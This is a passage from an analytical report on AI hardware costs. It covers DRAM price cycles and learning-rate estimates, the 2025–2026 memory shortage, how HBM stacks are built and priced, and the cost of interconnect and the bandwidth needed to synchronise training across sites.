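Repeated price crashes drove the other DRAM makers out of the market. A DRAM factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and its owner has to pay for it whether or not it runs. Makers therefore invest when prices are high, their new factories open at about the same time, and all of them keep running despite the resulting glut. IC Insights reports that total DRAM sales fell 8% in 2016 while the number of bits sold rose 40%, which implies that the price per bit fell by about a third. In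 2017 the number of bits sold grew 20% and the price per bit rose 47%, which left it about 3% below its 2015 level.

Slower density gains make these swings worse. When density rose 58% a year, makers could meet growing demand by upgrading the equipment in existing factories. At 7% a year, a 20% increase in demand requires about 12% more silicon, most of it from new factories. Shortages therefore last longer, and falling production costs offset less of the rise in price.

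Having few suppliers also loosens the link between cost and price. Economists describe this link with the pass-through rate, the change in price for each dollar of change in cost. Flamm notes that the rate equals one in a perfectly competitive industry with constant returns to scale, but can be higher or lower when sellers have market power. IC Insights suggested in 2018 that the three companies were trying to keep shareholders happy without driving customers away.

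### Estimating the learning rate

Estimating DRAM's learning rate, the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output, requires data on both price and bit growth. IC Insights gives bit growth only for 2016 and 2017, so an estimate for earlier years has to assume it.

Spending on DRAM equals the price per bit times the number of bits. If spending had stayed constant from 1978 to 2012 while the price fell 33% a year, the number of bits would have grown by 1/0.67, or 49% a year. Spending actually grew over those decades. Suppose it grew 10% a year:

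- Bits then grew by 1.10/0.67 = 1.64, or 64% a year.
- With steady growth, cumulative output rises at the same rate, which is 0.72 doublings a year.
- Each doubling multiplied the price by 0.67^(1/0.72) = 0.57, a learning rate of 43%.

The estimated learning rate depends only moderately on the assumption about spending. It is 50% if spending is constant and 38% if spending grows 20% a year.

After 2012, output growth slowed, so cumulative output no longer rose at the same rate as yearly output. If yearly output was 1 in 2012 and had grown 64% a year until then, all the DRAM made through 2012 adds up to 2.56. IC Insights' figures for bit growth, 40% in 2016 and 20% in 2017, average 30%, and five years at that rate add another 11.8. Cumulative output therefore rose 5.6-fold, or 2.5 doublings, while the price fell to 86% of its 2012 level. The learning rate was 1 − 0.86^(1/2.5), or 6%.

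The next table repeats the calculation for other periods. The last row uses the price of the 16-gigabit chip and an assumed 20% annual growth in the number of bits.

| Period | Price | Doublings of cumulative output | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–2012 | Fell 33% a year | 24 | 43% |
| 2012–2016 | Fell 13% a year | 2.0 | 23% |
| 2012–2017 | Fell 3% a year | 2.5 | 6% |
| 2016–2024 | Unchanged | 2.7 | 0% (about 10% after inflation) |

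DRAM prices fell more slowly mainly because the learning rate dropped. Slower growth in output explains only a small part of the change. If the learning rate had stayed at 43%, 2.5 doublings would have cut the price by 75% from 2012 to 2017, or 24% a year. That is slower than the earlier 33%, but much faster than the 3% that IC Insights found.

The later estimates are fragile for two reasons. First, adding 2017 alone lowers the learning rate from 23% to 6%, because a price cycle doesn't average out over a few doublings as it does over 24. Second, the experience curve assumes that volume determines cost, but price also affects volume. From January 2017 to January 2018, IC Insights found a correlation of −0.88 between the price of DRAM and year-over-year growth in bits, which it attributes to buyers cutting back when prices rise. The learning rate clearly fell after 2012, but its new level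 could be anywhere from 0% to the low 20s.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current standard type, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Fortune figures cited by TechRadar. That is a rise from $4.35 to $24 per gigabyte. Counterpoint's average price for all DRAM, including HBM, was $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, or about $15 per gigabyte. This was almost twice the price of server memory at the 2018 peak, though the two measures are not quite comparable.

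Counterpoint put worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Reports often pair this with a 4% rise in shipments, but that rise is measured from the previous quarter, according to *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. If shipments grew between 10% and 30% over the full year, the average price reached 3.6 to 4.3 times its level a year earlier. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that revenue grew 24.5% from the previous quarter. With 4% more bits shipped, that means the price rose about 20% in three months.

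AI makes ordinary DRAM scarcer in two ways. HBM takes up factory capacity, since it needs about twice the die area of standard DRAM for the same number of bits, and AI systems also use ordinary DRAM directly. Agents run programs and call other software, which keeps general-purpose processors (CPUs) busy as well as GPUs. According to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on the Counterpoint data, cloud AI systems have gone from one CPU for every four GPUs to one for every two. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as before. Revenue from standard DDR memory rose 500% in a year, while HBM revenue about doubled.

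Memory has become one of the largest costs of AI data centres. *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026), by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, estimates that DRAM and NAND flash, the memory used for storage, will account for 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expected total spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. If 2025 spending is set at 100, the total would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would account for 93 and then 202, leaving 105 and then 95 for processors, buildings, power and everything else.

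On those numbers, spending on everything except memory would fall 9% in 2027 even as the total rose by half. Multiplying projected total spending by FLOP per dollar would then overestimate how much compute companies buy, unless the price per FLOP already includes memory. TrendForce's estimates also include cloud companies' general-purpose servers, so memory's share of spending on AI systems alone may differ.

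In November TrendForce lowered its forecasts for 2027, which probably makes the 68% too high. The new figures are $1.15 trillion for DRAM, still 69% more than in 2026, and $419 billion for NAND, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Some cloud companies had begun to cut their orders for server memory, but TrendForce expected others to make up for the cuts.

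### Long-term contracts and when prices may settle

Buyers have responded by reserving supply years ahead. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes contracts of three to five years between memory makers and AI or cloud companies, many with a price ceiling. By the fourth quarter of 2026, such ceilings applied to about half of all DRAM purchases, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박지은, 2026). That was one reason TrendForce expected prices to rise more slowly. But the contracts also leave less memory for other buyers, so the prices those buyers pay can overstate what the largest AI companies pay.

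EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's 18 November forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices will rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, 5–10% and 3–8% in the first two quarters of 2027, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would leave prices 19–51% higher at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027 but doesn't expect the main new factories to start production until 2028.

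The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) that by 27 November TrendForce expected prices to be flat in the second half of 2027 and to fall in 2028. TrendForce cited US policy changes that could slow data centre construction, and possible changes in how Nvidia finances smaller cloud companies. Three weeks earlier, it had expected price rises to gain momentum in early 2027. The timing of the peak therefore depends heavily on how many data centres companies build, and forecasters are revising their estimates month by month.

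### Why a price surge does not refute a cost curve

The experience curve describes production cost, which the seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after manufacturing costs, links to the market price:

price = cost / (1 − margin)

When DRAM factories are at full capacity, makers cannot quickly produce more, so the price rises until enough buyers give up. PC and phone shipments were down about 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar. Makers were using largely the same factories and processes as a year earlier, so the price could rise fourfold without any change in the cost of producing a bit.

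Margins help separate the two explanations. Suppose the average price rose fourfold in a year while the cost stayed the same. A maker that had broken even before the rise would now have a 75% margin, and one that had a 40% margin would now have 85%. If costs had also risen fourfold, margins would not have changed.

Memory makers' profits are strong evidence of higher margins. All three large makers reported record profits for the third quarter of 2026. Samsung's operating profit was 107.4 trillion won, or about $80 billion, which exceeded its DRAM revenue of $72.8 billion. The profit includes earnings from flash memory and Samsung's other products, so it doesn't give a margin for DRAM alone. But a profit that large would be hard to explain if the cost of making memory had risen as fast as its price.

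At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, an 80% margin would put the cost at 38 cents per gigabit, or about $3 per gigabyte. 16-gigabit chips sold at that price per gigabyte in 2024. If the average cost of making DRAM in 2026 was no higher than that, makers kept at least 80% of the price. The true margin could be somewhat lower, because the average includes HBM, which is more expensive to make.

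When makers sell DRAM at a loss during a slump, a learning rate measured from a price peak to a trough exaggerates how fast costs are falling. Comparing one trough with the next gives a better estimate, because competition pushes prices close to cost in troughs.

*The Kernel's Write* argues that new factories may end the price spike caused by the shortage but won't end the plateau in cost per bit, because the capacitor problem will remain. Prices in the next trough will help test this. If bit output grows 20% a year, cumulative output will double about 1.4 times from 2024 to 2029. From a 2024 price of $3 per gigabyte, a learning rate of 43% would then give a 2029 price of about $1.40, a rate of 23% about $2.10, and a rate of 6% about $2.75, before inflation.

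## What does high-bandwidth memory cost, and which way is the price moving?

Chip designers paid an average of about $13 per gigabyte for HBM in 2026, and the price could reach about $30 in 2027. Both figures are converted from forecasts of $1.67 and $3.70 per gigabit that TrendForce presented on 18 November (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

DRAM cells are shrinking more slowly than they used to, in HBM as well as in ordinary DRAM, and stacking HBM's dies adds further costs. But manufacturing cost probably explains only a small part of the price jump expected in 2027.

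### How makers build a stack

An HBM stack has up to 16 DRAM dies on top of a control chip called the base die. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a later SemiAnalysis report, describes how makers turn DRAM wafers into stacks.

The maker etches tiny holes through each die and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and data up the stack but take up space. SK Hynix's DDR4 chips store 85% more bits per square millimetre than its HBM3 chips, so HBM needs nearly twice the silicon for the same capacity.

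Next, the maker fixes the wafer to a carrier and grinds down its back until the vias show. The dies must be thin because the stack has to be the same height as the processor beside it. The industry standard capped this height at 720 micrometres and later raised the cap to 775. The old limit leaves an average of 55 micrometres for each of the 13 chips in a 12-layer stack, including the gap to the next chip. The new limit leaves 46 for each chip in a 16-layer stack. Thinner dies bend and break more easily.

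The maker then bonds the dies together, aligning them to within a few micrometres. If each bond succeeds with probability y, a stack with n bonds works with probability yⁿ. At 99% per bond, 92% of 8-layer stacks work, 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks. One bad bond can ruin the whole stack, including its good dies. Patel and colleagues point out that real yields fall faster than this, because misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over many. They think makers lose even more dies before stacking, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power to the upper layers.

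Heat and warping also get worse as the memory stack gets taller. *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시* (이, 2026) reports that at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, SK Hynix presented packaging methods to control both, while Samsung focused on turning the base die into an active logic chip. The base die is already getting more expensive. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E, but for HBM4 it uses an advanced logic process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

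Finally, an HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to connect to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC therefore mounts the processor and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, in a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The stacks must sit right at the processor's edge, and two of its four edges are reserved for other connections. Once the other two are full, designers can add memory only by using denser dies or taller stacks.

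TrendForce estimates that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. HBM's larger dies account for a factor of about 1.85, and scrapped dies and stacks probably account for much of the rest.

### Six generations

Ma and Patterson list the maximum specifications of each generation:

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Dies per stack | Capacity per stack (GB) |
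|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

Bandwidth and capacity both grew 16-fold in 13 years, or about 24% a year, but only part of the capacity growth could have made a gigabyte cheaper. Makers quadrupled the number of dies in a stack, which takes four times as much silicon, and quadrupled the capacity of each die, partly by packing cells more densely.

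Actual products differ from these maximums. Each HBM4 stack in a Rubin GPU has 12 layers, holds 36 gigabytes and delivers 2.4 terabytes a second.

### Prices and cost shares up to 2025

Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, or 16% a year. From 2022 to 2025, the price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, roughly halved per gigabyte and fell 55% per unit of bandwidth. They attribute the rise in HBM prices to manufacturing and packaging, which get harder with more dies per stack and denser DRAM. They expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long run, despite the 2026 surge in all memory prices.

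The comparison sets an analyst's estimates of HBM contract prices against retail memory listings. The HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 figure must be a forecast. The paper's appendix reproduces McCallum's list of retail memory prices, which includes no HBM. The comparison supports the claim that HBM was getting more expensive relative to DRAM before the shortage, but it can't show how much of the rise came from production costs and how much from margins.

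Epoch AI estimated the cost of the HBM, logic dies, packaging and other parts in each AI chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, then multiplied these costs by the number of chips made each quarter. HBM's share of the total rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while the share for logic dies stayed at 13–14%.

Epoch puts the share at 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end if only the cost of HBM is uncertain. If the cost of every other component is also at the opposite extreme of its range, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. That combination of errors is unlikely, so the share almost certainly rose.

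HBM's share of component spending can rise even if the price per gigabyte doesn't, because designers are also putting more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

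### HBM4 prices in 2026 and 2027

According to a widely quoted figure, the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack will rise from about $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, attributes the figure to the newspaper Korea Economic Daily and describes the increase as a 121% rise in HBM4 contract prices.

The percentage seems to come from TrendForce's September forecast of a 121% rise in the average price of all HBM, not just HBM4, reported in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). Someone may have applied that percentage to a $600 stack, which gives $1,326.

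Other reports suggest that $1,300 is still about right. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *三星新一代HBM4報價 較現行旗艦晶片高逾2倍*, citing a different Korean newspaper, reports that Samsung is asking for a price in the mid-to-upper $4 range per gigabit. A 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits, so it would cost $1,296 at $4.50 per gigabit.

The next table converts the reported prices into common units. The last column uses the bandwidth per stack in Nvidia's products, 1.0 terabytes a second for HBM3E in the GB300 and 2.4 for HBM4 in Rubin.

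| Product and year | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte | Per 36 GB stack | Per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, 2026 (Hong Kong Economic Journal) | $1.50 | $12 | $430 | $430 |
| HBM4, 2026 (TrendForce, minimum) | $2.05 | $16 | $590 | $250 |
| HBM4, 2026 (Hart) | $2.08 | $17 | $600 | $250 |
| HBM3E, 2027 (TrendForce) | $2.30–2.50 | $18–20 | $660–720 | $660–720 |
| HBM4, 2027 (TrendForce) | $3.00–5.50 | $24–44 | $860–1,580 | $360–660 |
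| HBM4, 2027 (Hart) | $4.51 | $36 | $1,300 | $540 |

At the 2.05 terabytes a second that the HBM4 standard requires, Hart's prices would come to about $290 and $635 per terabyte a second.

In 2026, HBM4 cost about 40% more per gigabyte than HBM3E but about 40% less per unit of bandwidth. The saving per unit of bandwidth shrinks to 15% if both types run at the maximum speeds Ma and Patterson list. HBM4 was therefore a better deal for buyers who need bandwidth for decode, but not for those who need capacity. By 2027, HBM4 could cost more per unit of bandwidth than HBM3E did in 2026.

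The expected 122% rise in the average price comes from higher prices for each generation and a shift toward the more expensive HBM4. TrendForce expects HBM4 to go from 31% of HBM shipments in 2026 to 51% in 2027. If HBM4 cost $2.05 in 2026 and the average was $1.67, other HBM averaged $1.50. At those prices, the 2027 mix would average $1.78, 7% more than in 2026. So nearly all of the rise comes from higher prices for each generation.

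By Hart's figures, the HBM in a Rubin GPU with eight 36-gigabyte stacks would go from $4,800 to $10,400, with no change in the chip's FLOP/s. Starting from Epoch's late-2025 cost shares, a 122% rise in HBM prices, with other component costs unchanged, would raise the chip's total component cost by 77% and HBM's share of it to 79%. How much more customers pay depends on how much of the increase the chip designers absorb. TrendForce (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia plans to charge over 15% more for its Rubin and Blackwell servers from early 2027.

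### Cost, scarcity and the price of a wafer

Estimates of what HBM4 costs to make are rare. Parameter reports that Samsung was negotiating a price of about $700 per stack in early 2026, and that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated this would give Samsung an operating margin of 50–60%. That implies a cost of $280 to $350 per stack, or $8 to $10 per gigabyte if the stack holds 36 gigabytes.

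TrendForce's *Advancement to HBM4 Will Entail Higher Costs* puts the cost of an HBM4 wafer at $7,000–8,000, three to four times that of a traditional DRAM wafer. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so at HBM3's density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre it holds about 11,300 gigabits. The silicon for a 36-gigabyte stack would therefore cost about $190. Scrap, the base die and stacking would add to this figure, while HBM4's denser dies would reduce it. This rough figure is compatible with the margin estimate.

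If a stack costs $350 to make and sells for $1,300, the maker's margin is 73%. More expensive manufacturing contributes to the price of HBM4, but it can't explain a doubling within one generation.

The better explanation is that HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers. If HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit, it must sell for three to four times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. HBM3E exceeded that in the second quarter of 2025, when it cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025).

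Then ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply. Makers renegotiate many DRAM contracts every quarter but usually set HBM prices once a year, so HBM prices lagged. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) found that a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue than a wafer of DDR5 server memory in the first quarter of 2026. By June, suppliers were demanding 2027 prices that would close this gap, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026).

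Even at the prices forecast for 2027, HBM may bring in less revenue per wafer than ordinary DRAM. The average price of all DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. HBM needs an estimated three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabit, so it would have to sell for $5.70 to $7.60 per gigabit to match that revenue, well above the 2027 forecast of $3.70. The comparison is crude, since the wafer ratio is an estimate and the DRAM average includes some HBM. But it suggests that HBM prices could remain high even if AI demand stops growing, as long as ordinary DRAM stays expensive.

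Analysts have had trouble predicting these prices even a few months ahead. In October 2025, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to fall in 2026 because the three suppliers were competing harder. Two months later, Samsung and SK Hynix raised HBM3E contract prices for 2026 by about 20%, according to Asia Business Daily. In August 2026, UBS predicted that average HBM prices would rise 79% in 2027, and five weeks later TrendForce predicted 121%. The uncertainty about 2027 is now smaller, because Samsung and SK Hynix said in their third-quarter earnings calls that they had agreed volumes and prices with their main customers (권, 2026, *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*).

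### Four buyers and a fixed supply

AI chip designers cannot get more HBM by outbidding buyers in other industries, because they already buy nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. To get more logic dies, they can outbid phone and PC makers for TSMC's capacity.

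To get these shares, Epoch estimated how many chips each company had made, including unsold stock at Nvidia and AMD, and multiplied by the parts each chip needs. It then divided by total supply, shifting the supply figures to allow for the 8 to 16 weeks between making a component and shipping the finished chip. For HBM, it measured supply in dollars, using Micron's market estimates of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. An error in those estimates or in the assumed price per gigabyte would therefore change the HBM share directly. The gap between the HBM and logic shares is so large that such errors probably wouldn't eliminate it.

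Packaging was the scarcest component in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity, and HBM became the bottleneck. US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, who had been buying a good part of the supply, but American demand more than made up for the loss.

TrendForce expects memory to remain a tighter constraint than advanced packaging. It forecasts that the combined TSV capacity of Samsung and SK Hynix will rise 42% by the end of 2027, from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month, while capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging will rise 83%.

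Designers are responding by using less memory per chip. TrendForce expects 8-layer HBM4 stacks to overtake 12-layer ones in the second half of 2027. Nvidia aims to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs despite the shortage, according to industry contacts cited by the investment bank Cantor (박 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*).

An 8-layer stack costs 10–20% more per gigabyte, because fewer DRAM dies share the cost of the base die. This premium reveals how much of the price doesn't depend on capacity. Let B be the price of the base die and other fixed parts, and d the price of each DRAM layer, with 3 gigabytes per layer. The ratio of the two prices per gigabyte is

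[(B + 8d) / 24] / [(B + 12d) / 36]

A ratio of 1.1 gives B = 3d and a ratio of 1.2 gives B = 8d, so the fixed parts would make up 20–40% of the price of a 12-layer stack.

An 8-layer stack has two thirds of the capacity of a 12-layer stack and costs 73–80% as much. If its bandwidth is the same, each unit of bandwidth costs 20–27% less. A GPU with shorter stacks can generate text for each user just as fast if the model still fits, but it has less room for the model and users' conversations.

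### Does HBM have an experience curve?

Decades of prices are enough to estimate a learning rate for ordinary DRAM, but the price data for HBM are too thin. Makers sell HBM only to chip designers, under confidential contracts, and there is no public spot market. Stanford's price collection has only scattered HBM estimates from TrendForce and SemiAnalysis, some dated only to the year.

Prices also differ between buyers of the same product. Cantor's contacts said SK Hynix's HBM4 cost $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD. 권 reported in October that SK Hynix was renegotiating the price of some HBM4 up from a lower level to the low $3 range per gigabit, or roughly $25 per gigabyte. With a spread this wide, a curve fitted to a few yearly points could easily reflect which customer an analyst asked about.

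A rough calculation still shows the direction. The HBM market roughly tripled, from about $18 billion in 2024 to an estimated $54.6 billion in 2026. The calculation assumes that the price per gigabyte rose 16% in 2025, in line with Ma and Patterson, and 10% in 2026. The 2026 figure is about the middle of the 1–22% range that analysts forecast in January for the three makers, according to S&P Global (2026).

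- The price rose 1.16 × 1.10 = 1.28-fold, so the number of bits sold each year grew 3.03 / 1.28 = 2.4-fold.
- If output grew steadily, cumulative output also grew 2.4-fold, which is 1.25 doublings.
- Each doubling multiplied the price by 1.28^(1/1.25) = 1.22, a learning rate of −22%.

Faster growth in output would bring the rate closer to zero, but the rate would stay negative as long as the price rose. A negative rate doesn't mean that makers got worse at producing HBM, because the price includes a growing margin and the product changed from HBM3 to HBM3E to HBM4 over the period.

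One way to account for changing products is to track a single generation, as Flamm's index does for DRAM. In the figures above, the price of HBM3E rises from $1.50 per gigabit in 2026 to a forecast $2.30–2.50 in 2027, even though makers will have more experience making it by then. The evidence on production costs is even thinner, because the margin estimate covers only one generation at one point in time.

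The way HBM stacks are built suggests that their cost follows a sawtooth pattern, falling within each generation and jumping at the start of the next, around a trend close to that of ordinary DRAM. Yields should improve as makers gain experience, and according to Hart, SK Hynix reports that its HBM4 yields are approaching those of HBM3E. Raising yield from 60% to 90% lowers the cost of a working stack by a third, but yield cannot exceed 100%, so little is left to gain after that until a new generation with more layers starts the process again. The cost of the silicon itself depends on DRAM density, which has been improving slowly.

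Bandwidth, unlike capacity, can increase without shrinking the memory cell. HBM4 doubled the number of data connections per stack, and its 2026 price per unit of bandwidth was 15–40% below that of HBM3E. If HBM prices have a downward trend, it is more likely to appear in dollars per terabyte per second, compared across generations, than in dollars per gigabyte. But Ma and Patterson's figures show the price per unit of bandwidth rising from 2023 to 2025, so the only evidence for a downward trend is the change from HBM3E to HBM4.

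HBM's market price will probably stay well above its cost for several years. 황 (2026) reports in *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수* that the research firm Omdia expects HBM prices to start falling in 2030, after new factories begin operating in 2028 and 2029. The decline could come sooner if ordinary DRAM gets cheaper before then, because makers would gain less by switching wafers away from HBM.

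## What does interconnect cost, and how much of it does AI need?

Interconnect is harder to price than memory because many links come bundled with servers, and the cost figures for whole clusters are single estimates from 2025 and 2026, which aren't enough to establish a trend or a learning rate. Link speeds are better documented, and they fall steeply with distance.

### Speed by distance

Nvidia quotes NVLink speeds as the total for both directions, but network speeds in gigabits per second for one direction. The next table converts both to gigabytes per second per GPU in one direction. For Rubin, it uses the reduced NVLink speed that PCWPlus reported in November 2026.

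| GB/s per GPU, one direction | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, inside a scale-up system | 450 | 900 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Network between racks | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| NVLink speed ÷ network speed | 9 | 18 | 9 | 7.5 |

Bandwidth between racks has grown slightly faster than NVLink bandwidth since 2022, but it is still far lower. The bigger change is that NVLink now connects more GPUs. An H100 could reach 7 others at full NVLink speed, while a GPU in a GB200 or Rubin rack can reach 71.

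Links between sites have no standard speed per GPU, because the speed depends on how much fibre a company lays. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, as 200 terabits a second. The network ports of 125 Rubin GPUs, fewer than two racks, could fill it.

### What the links cost

NVLink comes as part of a server or rack, so it has no separate market price. Estimates of what data centres spend on "networking" therefore leave out the fastest links.

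*The AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a report by the consultancy Creative Strategies, divides about $716 billion of spending into $430 billion for computing hardware, $214 billion for buildings, power and cooling, and $72 billion (10%) for networking. The networking figure is only a rough guide because the consultancy's method isn't public. Epoch AI also ranks networking among the three largest costs of a data centre, along with servers and the building, but it counts all cluster spending outside the servers as networking.

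These estimates give a crude price for bandwidth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion in May 2026. If 10% of that goes on networking and the site holds about 370,000 GB200 GPUs, the network costs around $10,000 per GPU. At 400 gigabits a second per GPU, that is about $26 per gigabit per second.

The switches are a small part of this. Epoch priced a Broadcom Tomahawk 5 switch, which handles 51.2 terabits a second, at about $20,000, or 39 cents per gigabit per second. But data often crosses several switches between racks, and each optical link needs a transceiver at both ends to turn electrical signals into light and back. Cables, network adapters and sellers' margins add to the cost.

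If networking is 10% of a data centre's cost, halving its price would cut the total by only 5%. Interconnect affects forecasts mainly by limiting which chips can work closely together, and much of that limit comes from copper.

### Copper and optics

Copper cables are cheap and need no transceivers, but a signal in copper fades with distance, and it fades faster at higher frequencies, so faster links have a shorter reach. Ethernet standards for plain copper cables specify about 5 metres at 25 gigabits a second per lane (a single channel within a cable), 3 metres at 50, 2 metres at 100 and about 1 metre at 200, the lane speed in Nvidia's newest network switches. Chips that clean up and resend the signal can extend the reach, but they use more power and add delay.

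At these speeds, copper can connect GPUs in one rack but not GPUs several racks apart. A larger scale-up system needs optical links for at least part of its traffic, and NVLink carries so much data that these would be expensive. Each GPU in a GB200 rack can send 7.2 terabits a second over NVLink, as much as nine 800-gigabit transceivers. Counting both ends of each link, an all-optical version of the rack would need 1,296 transceivers. At $500 each, a price chosen only for illustration, they would cost about $650,000, more than a fifth of the roughly $3 million Epoch gives for the whole rack.

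Co-packaged optics are meant to reduce this cost. A conventional transceiver plugs into the front of a switch, so the electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach it, and a signal processor then has to restore the signal. Co-packaged optics convert the signal to light right beside the switch chip. NVIDIA says this cuts the signal loss in its new Ethernet switches from about 22 decibels, which leaves 0.6% of the signal's power, to 4, which leaves 40%. It also says the network becomes about five times as power-efficient.

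These are the manufacturer's figures, and they apply to the network between racks. If similar optics became cheap enough for NVLink, distance would no longer confine scale-up systems to a single rack. Until then, links too long for copper will cost more, regardless of GPU prices.

### What training has to send

Training splits a model's work across chips in several ways, and each creates its own kind of traffic. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Fabric*, a paper by engineers at the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems, describe the main ones:

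- **Gradients.** In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the groups combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust each parameter.
- **Activations.** In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of each layer and must combine their intermediate results, or activations, at every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a few layers and passes its activations on to the next.
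- **Expert routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model, chips send each token to whichever chips hold its chosen experts, then collect the results. Nearly every chip may need to exchange data with every other, in unpredictable bursts.

Activations usually need far more bandwidth than gradients. For example, suppose a group of chips trains a dense model with 72 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. The group processes 393,000 tokens per step and splits every layer across its chips, with two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At two bytes per number, it has to combine about 2.1 terabytes of activations per step. Its gradients take up only 144 gigabytes, about a fourteenth as much, and their size doesn't grow with the number of tokens.

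Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism and as much expert routing as possible inside the scale-up system, and send mainly gradients over slower links. Switches can also reduce traffic by adding up gradients, as the NVLink switches in a Rubin rack do, so the GPUs don't pass partial sums to one another. NVIDIA says this can halve the traffic for such sums.

Large models are harder to train on clusters without specialised links. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in Europe. Simpson says interconnect bottlenecks were one reason people had thought such a run infeasible, and credits flexible training software with making it possible.

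### Synchronising a trillion parameters

Suppose several sites train copies of a one-trillion-parameter model and combine their gradients after every step. The calculation follows the method Epoch AI used for a larger model.

- At 16 bits per parameter, one set of gradients is 16 terabits.
- The sites form a ring and pass partial sums around it in both directions. Each link then carries about 16 terabits each way, however many sites there are.
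- If a step takes 5 seconds to compute and synchronisation may add 5%, the sites have 250 milliseconds.
- Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a 4,800-kilometre ring uses 24 milliseconds of that, which leaves 226.

Each link therefore needs 16 / 0.226 = 71 terabits a second, about a third of MAREA's capacity. If each fibre pair carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second, as Epoch assumes, two pairs are enough.

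The required bandwidth depends heavily on how long each training step takes. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps. If they were spread over 100 days, each would take 37 seconds, and the required bandwidth would fall to about 9 terabits a second.

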